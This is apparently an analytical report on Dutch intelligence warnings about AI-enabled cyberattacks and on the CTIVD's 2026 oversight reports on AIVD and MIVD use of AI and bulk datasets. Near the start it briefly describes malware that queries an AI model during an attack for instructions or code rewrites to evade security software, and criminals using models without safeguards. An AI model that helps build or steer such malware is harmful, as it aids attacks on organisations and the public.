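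The NCTV was more specific in November, according to Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt* (2026). It said hackers had long used AI to choose targets and write phishing emails, but were now also using it in the attacks themselves. AI writes and refines malware, and the malware can contact an AI model during an attack to get instructions or have its code rewritten. This could defeat security software that looks for known malicious code. If the model runs elsewhere, though, the malware has to communicate with it, and defenders can look for that traffic.

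The NCTV also listed dozens of cyber incidents around the world since August 2025, including a data theft at the telecom company Odido and Russia's hacking of cameras along military routes. It noted that both criminals and states were using AI more often. Nieuws.nl does not report how many of the incidents involved AI, so the list is weak evidence of AI's effect. The NCTV concluded that a disruptive cyber incident would eventually hit the Netherlands. The justice minister, David van Weel, was more optimistic and pointed out that defenders can also use AI to find vulnerabilities. The NCTV partly agrees and thinks AI may even become necessary for defence as attacks speed up.

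### How far outsiders can check the claims

The 2024 analysis is the easiest of these assessments to check, because it cites its sources in more than a hundred notes. One source is a study by RAND, an American research organisation, that found the language models of the time could not produce biological weapons. A reader can look it up and see whether newer tests reach the same result. The claim that Russian hackers automate attacks with AI is much harder to check. The AIVD has not published its evidence, so an outsider cannot tell whether the service saw one such attack or hundreds. Publishing the evidence might show the hackers how the AIVD watches them.

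Members of parliament can see more than the public. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, the interior ministry, shares the AIVD's full annual plan with parliament's intelligence committee but keeps it secret from the public. In April 2025, ministers also sent parliament a letter with the facts behind a passage in the AIVD's 2024 annual report. The Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, recorded that only its members could read the letter, in confidence. This access allows some democratic control, but it does not help a company decide how much to spend on security.

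Outsiders can test what AI models can do. The AFM, the financial regulator, cites the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. It also cites an advisory from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, on "hype vs. reality" in using AI to find vulnerabilities. Tests like these can support the claim that attackers have better tools, but they cannot show which attackers use them or whom they will target.

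Some of the AIVD's claims are difficult to test even in principle. It estimates that the Netherlands and its allies probably detect and stop only a small share of Chinese cyberattacks in time. That may well be right, given how long SALT TYPHOON stayed hidden in telecom networks, but nobody can count undetected attacks. The AIVD also has an interest in how serious the threat appears, because it argues in the same report that the law governing its work needs to change. That doesn't justify dismissing its warnings, but those supported by a specific case deserve more weight.

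### Which attackers to plan for

The published assessments connect AI to some attackers much more firmly than to others.

| Attacker | What the Dutch services report | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Spying on governments, preparing sabotage, taking over chat accounts | Partly automated attacks and fake profiles |
| China | Stealing technology, breaking into telecom networks | Chiefly a technology it wants; also a tool for gathering intelligence |
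| North Korea | Stealing cryptocurrency, and sensitive data when it can | No specific use in the AIVD's 2025 report |
| Iran | Hacking critics, journalists and Middle East experts | No specific use in the AIVD's 2025 report |
| Criminals | Phishing and malware | Models without safeguards; growing use, according to the NCTV |

Most organisations should plan first for criminals who use readily available models, since these attackers need no political reason to choose a victim. The NCTV's *Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands 2025* (2025) advises the average organisation not to fixate on the complex threat landscape. Many incidents happen because basic security is missing, and a more complicated threat does not always need a more complicated defence. The NCTV gave this advice despite finding, as Security Management's *Cybersecuritybeeld 2025* reports, that generative AI makes attacks easier.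 The seven organisations also put the basics first in 2026. For example, installing updates promptly and being able to restore systems after an attack helps a hospital whether or not AI wrote the malware.

A company that develops AI or makes chip equipment should also prepare for states that are willing to wait for results, above all China. It needs to know who is behind an investor, who will really receive an order, and which employees can copy its most valuable designs. It should also monitor the routers and other "edge devices" that connect its network to the internet. In October 2026, the MIVD and the AIVD warned that Chinese attacks through such devices would increase sharply in the coming years.

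## How the AIVD's own use of AI is overseen

The AIVD also uses AI on the data it collects for its investigations. Most of the people in its largest datasets have nothing to do with any threat, so Dutch law limits how the service may obtain, search and keep this data. The CTIVD, which oversees the AIVD and the MIVD, published two reports in 2026 on how well the two services comply with those limits.

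### What the services use AI for

Both services use AI to sort and analyse data quickly and to write summaries, according to Nieuws.nl's *CTIVD* (2026). They usually build the systems themselves, or buy them and largely adapt them to their own work. Dutch law uses the wider term automated data analysis (GDA), which includes combining datasets and searching them for patterns. Ordinary software can do much of this without AI.

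The most sensitive material is in bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people and organisations the services are not investigating and will not investigate. Examples in the CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) include a telecom provider's subscriber list, the national vehicle register and airline passenger data. The services can use these datasets to look up who uses a phone number, or to search for patterns that reveal a threat they did not know about.

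The ministers responsible for the two services describe some of these uses in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). The services analyse shipping movements in the North Sea to work out what foreign ships intend, and check whether a suspect has links to a hostile state. The ministers argue that such checks let the services use fewer phone taps. That is plausible, but avoiding a tap on one suspect may depend on storing data about a great many other people.

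### The rules and who checks them

The Wiv 2017 allows the services to process data only for a specific purpose and only as far as their work requires. Any intrusion on privacy must be proportionate to that purpose. With narrow exceptions, the services may not process data about someone's health, religion, race, union membership or sex life. The act also makes them responsible for the quality of their algorithms and models, and forbids them to take measures against a person based solely on the result of an automated analysis.

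Two sets of temporary rules apply to bulk data. Under a ministerial regulation, the service assesses how far each dataset intrudes on privacy, and the minister then sets one of three levels of access. At the standard level, any employee who needs the data for their work may see it. At the restricted level, an intelligence team needs permission, which lasts up to 12 months. At the strictly restricted level, the team also needs a manager's approval for what it looks up.

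The temporary act on cyber operations and bulk datasets took effect on 1 July 2024. The services have 18 months before they must destroy a bulk dataset obtained through a special power, such as hacking, and the minister can extend that period by a year at a time. For investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes, the act moved some checks from before an operation to during it.

The EU AI Act adds little oversight, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption would probably not cover a program that the AIVD used only for its payroll. But the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as documentation and human oversight, do not apply to intelligence work, so any such safeguards have to come from Dutch law or the services' own policy.

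The TIB (Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden), an independent permission board, checks beforehand whether the use of special powers is lawful. Most of these powers require the minister's permission, a TIB check, or both. If the TIB finds a permission unlawful, the service may not use the power.

The CTIVD reviews the services' work both during and after an operation. It usually makes recommendations, which ministers can refuse, but its rulings on complaints can be binding. If a minister decides to keep a bulk dataset for longer, the temporary act lets the CTIVD overrule that decision and have the data destroyed, although the minister can appeal.

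The TIB mainly checks how the services obtain data. It does not normally rule on a dataset they buy, or on a model they build from data they already hold. Reviewing their use of AI therefore falls mostly to the CTIVD, often after a system is already in use.

### Warnings in 2020 and 2022

The CTIVD had already found in 2020 that turning law and policy into daily practice needed attention, according to its *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026). The finding appeared in the CTIVD's fourth progress report on how the services were introducing the Wiv 2017.

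Two other reports that year, on datasets obtained by hacking and on airline passenger data, raised concerns about the safeguards for bulk data. Ministers responded with the regulation on access, as interior minister Heerma (2026) and the defence minister explained in answers to parliament in August. In 2022, after a complaint by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD's complaints department ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets. The services had kept data on millions of people for far too long, according to the group's article *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in*.

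Report 74 (February 2022), covered in the AIVD's *CTIVD-rapport NR 74 over Automated OSINT* (2022), examined how both services automatically search open sources. The CTIVD had to work out what counts as open, because the Wiv's explanatory notes describe an open source as one that anyone can consult without a "threshold" but do not define that term. The committee therefore borrowed from the rules for police research. It also treated the criminal ban on handling stolen data, in force since March 2019, as a guide to how the services should deal with leaked datasets.

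### Report 84 on bulk datasets

The CTIVD completed report 84 in June 2026, and the ministers sent it to parliament on 1 July. The report covers what the services do with bulk datasets once they have them. It leaves out how they acquire the data, what they share with foreign services, and data from large-scale interception such as cable tapping, which has stricter rules. The investigators searched the services' systems, read internal policies and permission requests, and interviewed staff. They also followed a sample of datasets, chosen for their risk, through several stages of use. The report has no secret version, and the CTIVD says the public one includes everything it found to be unlawful or careless.

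| What the CTIVD found | Its judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had access to restricted or strictly restricted data without valid authorisation | Unlawful | The services are building an application that links access to the length of the permission |
| Departments used bulk data for "supporting" work without the bulk data safeguards | Unlawful | The ministers agree that the practice has no legal basis and will address it in the new act |
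| Some datasets missed their periodic review or had it late | Unlawful | The services have completed the reviews and now track the dates centrally |
| The MIVD stored bulk data with no valid end date | Unlawful | The MIVD destroyed the data during the investigation |
| Controls on restricted and strictly restricted data were too weak | Careless | The services will manage authorisations more precisely |
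| Logs could not properly show whether access was authorised | Careless | The services will extend the logs as far as is technically feasible |
| The services rely on individual staff to report possible bulk datasets | Risk | The ministers point to training and central coordination |
| Deleting data by hand could leave some of it behind | Risk | No separate recommendation |

The finding on supporting work is the most relevant to AI, because the CTIVD gives improving models or applications as an example of such work. The services had exempted the datasets used for this work from the rules on retention, data reduction and access levels. They argued that only a few employees could see the data and these employees worked separately from the intelligence teams. The CTIVD considered this separation a reasonable safeguard in practice, but found nothing in the law that allowed the exemption.

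The ministers say the datasets contain mostly technical data and very little personal data, and that the services' own policy allows the exemption only where the intrusion is slight. This may be true, but nobody outside the services routinely checked it, because these datasets skipped the procedure in which the minister sets an access level and the CTIVD is notified. The ministers want to agree with the CTIVD on what to do until the new act takes effect.

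The AIVD advises others to make their models auditable, but its own logs are weak. The logs show who requested which data. However, authorisation rules change and staff move between departments, so the services often cannot tell afterwards whether a person was entitled to the data at the time. They also struggle to see what the person did with the data after the search.

The CTIVD found that the services handled bulk data properly in the intelligence investigations it examined. It saw no sign of improper algorithms, and its sample contained none of the prohibited kinds of data. But the staff in these cases looked up specific details, such as a name or number, so the finding is poor evidence about AI systems that search a whole dataset for patterns.

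The CTIVD criticises some practices in the report without calling them unlawful or careless. For example, the services filter out irrelevant data before analysts can use a dataset, but the CTIVD found that they kept the raw version for disproportionately long. The ministers agreed to shorten this period, but want the services to keep all the data briefly in case a foreign partner supplies information that makes more of it useful.

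The ministers and the CTIVD also disagree about leaked data. The services sometimes classed a dataset as publicly accessible when they could not establish that it was, or because someone had briefly offered it for sale online. This classification can help justify a lighter access level. The CTIVD called the practice debatable but not unlawful, and pointed out that the people in a leaked dataset usually had not published the data themselves.

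The ministers agreed to treat a dataset as non-public when its status is unclear. They rejected the word "debatable", partly because of report 74 and partly because some paid sources are classed as public in the notes to the new code of criminal procedure. Their argument about the legal category is fair, but it does not answer the CTIVD's point that whether data is for sale is a poor guide to how intrusive it is. The disagreement may matter less in practice, because the ministers also say that the nature of the data ultimately determines the access level.

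The CTIVD made thirteen recommendations. In an internal note published with the Dutch government's reply, officials called this an exceptionally high number for the committee. They warned the minister that people might see the report as confirmation that the AIVD does "scary" things with citizens' data. The ministers fully or partly accepted most of the recommendations, some with caveats about cost and technical limits.

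### The recommendation the ministers rejected

The fourth recommendation was for a framework for deciding when the services should assess several bulk datasets together. They normally judge how intrusive each dataset is on its own, although an investigator may later combine them.

If one dataset links names to phone numbers and another links phone numbers to locations, combining them could show a named person's movements, which neither dataset shows alone. Automated analysis makes this more important because it can find such connections quickly and across many more sources than an analyst could compare by hand.

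The ministers gave two reasons for refusing. The services follow the regulation, under which they are to assess each dataset separately unless several really form one set. The ministers also feared that the services might have to assess all their datasets together, which would put even a harmless one under heavy restrictions. They added that the services may not split a dataset to get a lighter access level unless they destroy the more intrusive data.

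The second reason is weak because the CTIVD asked only for a way to decide which combinations of datasets matter, not for every combination to count. That could have exempted harmless datasets. The ban on splitting datasets does not solve the problem, because the two in the example were never a single dataset. The ministers are right about what the regulation requires, but they could change the regulation.

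### Report 86 on AI

Report 86 followed on 21 September 2026. It was an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis at both services, which the CTIVD carried out in 2025 and 2026. In an annual report, the CTIVD lists such studies separately from in-depth investigations like the one on bulk datasets. The summary of report 86 describes missing safeguards but does not call any particular use of AI unlawful or careless.

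The CTIVD concluded that the services were developing and using AI faster than they were introducing rules, safeguards and training in how to use it. It found no central direction or overview of the systems. It also found that the services were still not putting law and policy into practice adequately, which had been its concern in 2020. It expected them to use AI on a larger scale, which could leave the rules, safeguards and training further behind.

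Nieuws.nl reports that the AIVD's rules for AI differ between departments and are sometimes unclear, and that not every employee knows which systems use AI. The AIVD therefore depends heavily on the people who manage the systems. The CTIVD considers them capable but sees this dependence as a vulnerability. If one of them left, a department could lose the only person who knew what its model was suitable for.

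The lack of a good overview of the AI in use also makes it hard for the CTIVD to judge whether the services follow the rules, according to the broadcaster NOS, cited in *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, an article on the Dutch opinion site Joop. The absence of findings of unlawfulness in the summary is therefore weak evidence that all the systems comply.

The ministers sent the report to parliament the same day with a three-page reply, the Dutch government's *Beleidsreactie van de CTIVD op rapport nr. 86 inzake verkennend onderzoek* (2026). In July, they had accepted a recommendation to strengthen central control over bulk data, but said some processes would have to stay with individual departments. The CTIVD will now discuss with the services how they will report on their progress with AI and by when they will take the necessary steps.

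### Bits of Freedom and the new act

Bits of Freedom sees report 84 as proof that the services did not learn from having to destroy data. Its most serious charge is that the services "appear to be training their own AI" on the data of citizens, who cannot opt out, and that they are not allowed to do so.

Bits of Freedom's suspicion goes further than the CTIVD's finding. The committee found that departments had unlawfully skipped the safeguards in supporting work, and it mentions improving models as an example of such work. It did not report that the services had trained AI on private messages, or that training a model is always illegal. It suggested a legal basis for supporting work, with suitable safeguards, if the services really need it. Still, the suspicion is reasonable, and the services could answer it by publishing what kinds of data they use to build models.

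The group also says the services seem to buy data from breaches. This claim has more support, since the CTIVD describes datasets offered for sale online that may come from a leak. NL Times' *Dutch intelligence agencies accused of privacy breaches in large-scale data processing* (2026) also lists data that hackers stole and then sold or shared as a possible source of bulk datasets.

The government is preparing a new act to replace the Wiv 2017 and wants to give the services wider powers. Joop quotes the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, as saying that the services need these powers to respond "faster and in a more targeted way" to clear adversaries. The ministers also argue that the current rules are a patchwork and create paperwork that makes human error more likely. Bits of Freedom fears that the new act will weaken oversight, and it wants the overseer to have binding powers. In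 late August 2026, the ministers said the bill was still in preparation.

The argument that the rules are a patchwork supports simpler rules more than wider powers. The CTIVD found that the existing safeguards for bulk data are adequate and that the main risks lie in how the services apply them, and the ministers agree. A new act would not by itself fix the logs or make clear to staff which systems use AI. Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told parliament that the services had "adequate controls" where they could not automate a safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with the CTIVD's finding on access to restricted data. Since April 2023 the services have had an internal system for reporting breaches of the rules, which the CTIVD monitors. The ministers plan to tell parliament about such incidents only in public annual reports or through other appropriate channels.

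The CTIVD's experience with its binding power supports Bits of Freedom's argument. The committee has not formally used this power over bulk datasets since the temporary act took effect. It was once ready to use it, and the service then withdrew its request to keep the dataset longer.

That power covers only datasets obtained through special powers such as hacking. For datasets that the services buy or receive from informants or foreign partners, the head of the service decides after one to three years whether to delete them, and the CTIVD cannot overrule that decision. Yet the CTIVD found that these datasets more often needed restricted access, because their contents were more sensitive. It recommended that the new act base the rules on how far a dataset intrudes on people's privacy, regardless of how the services obtained it. The ministers said in July that they would consider this but had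 not made a final decision.
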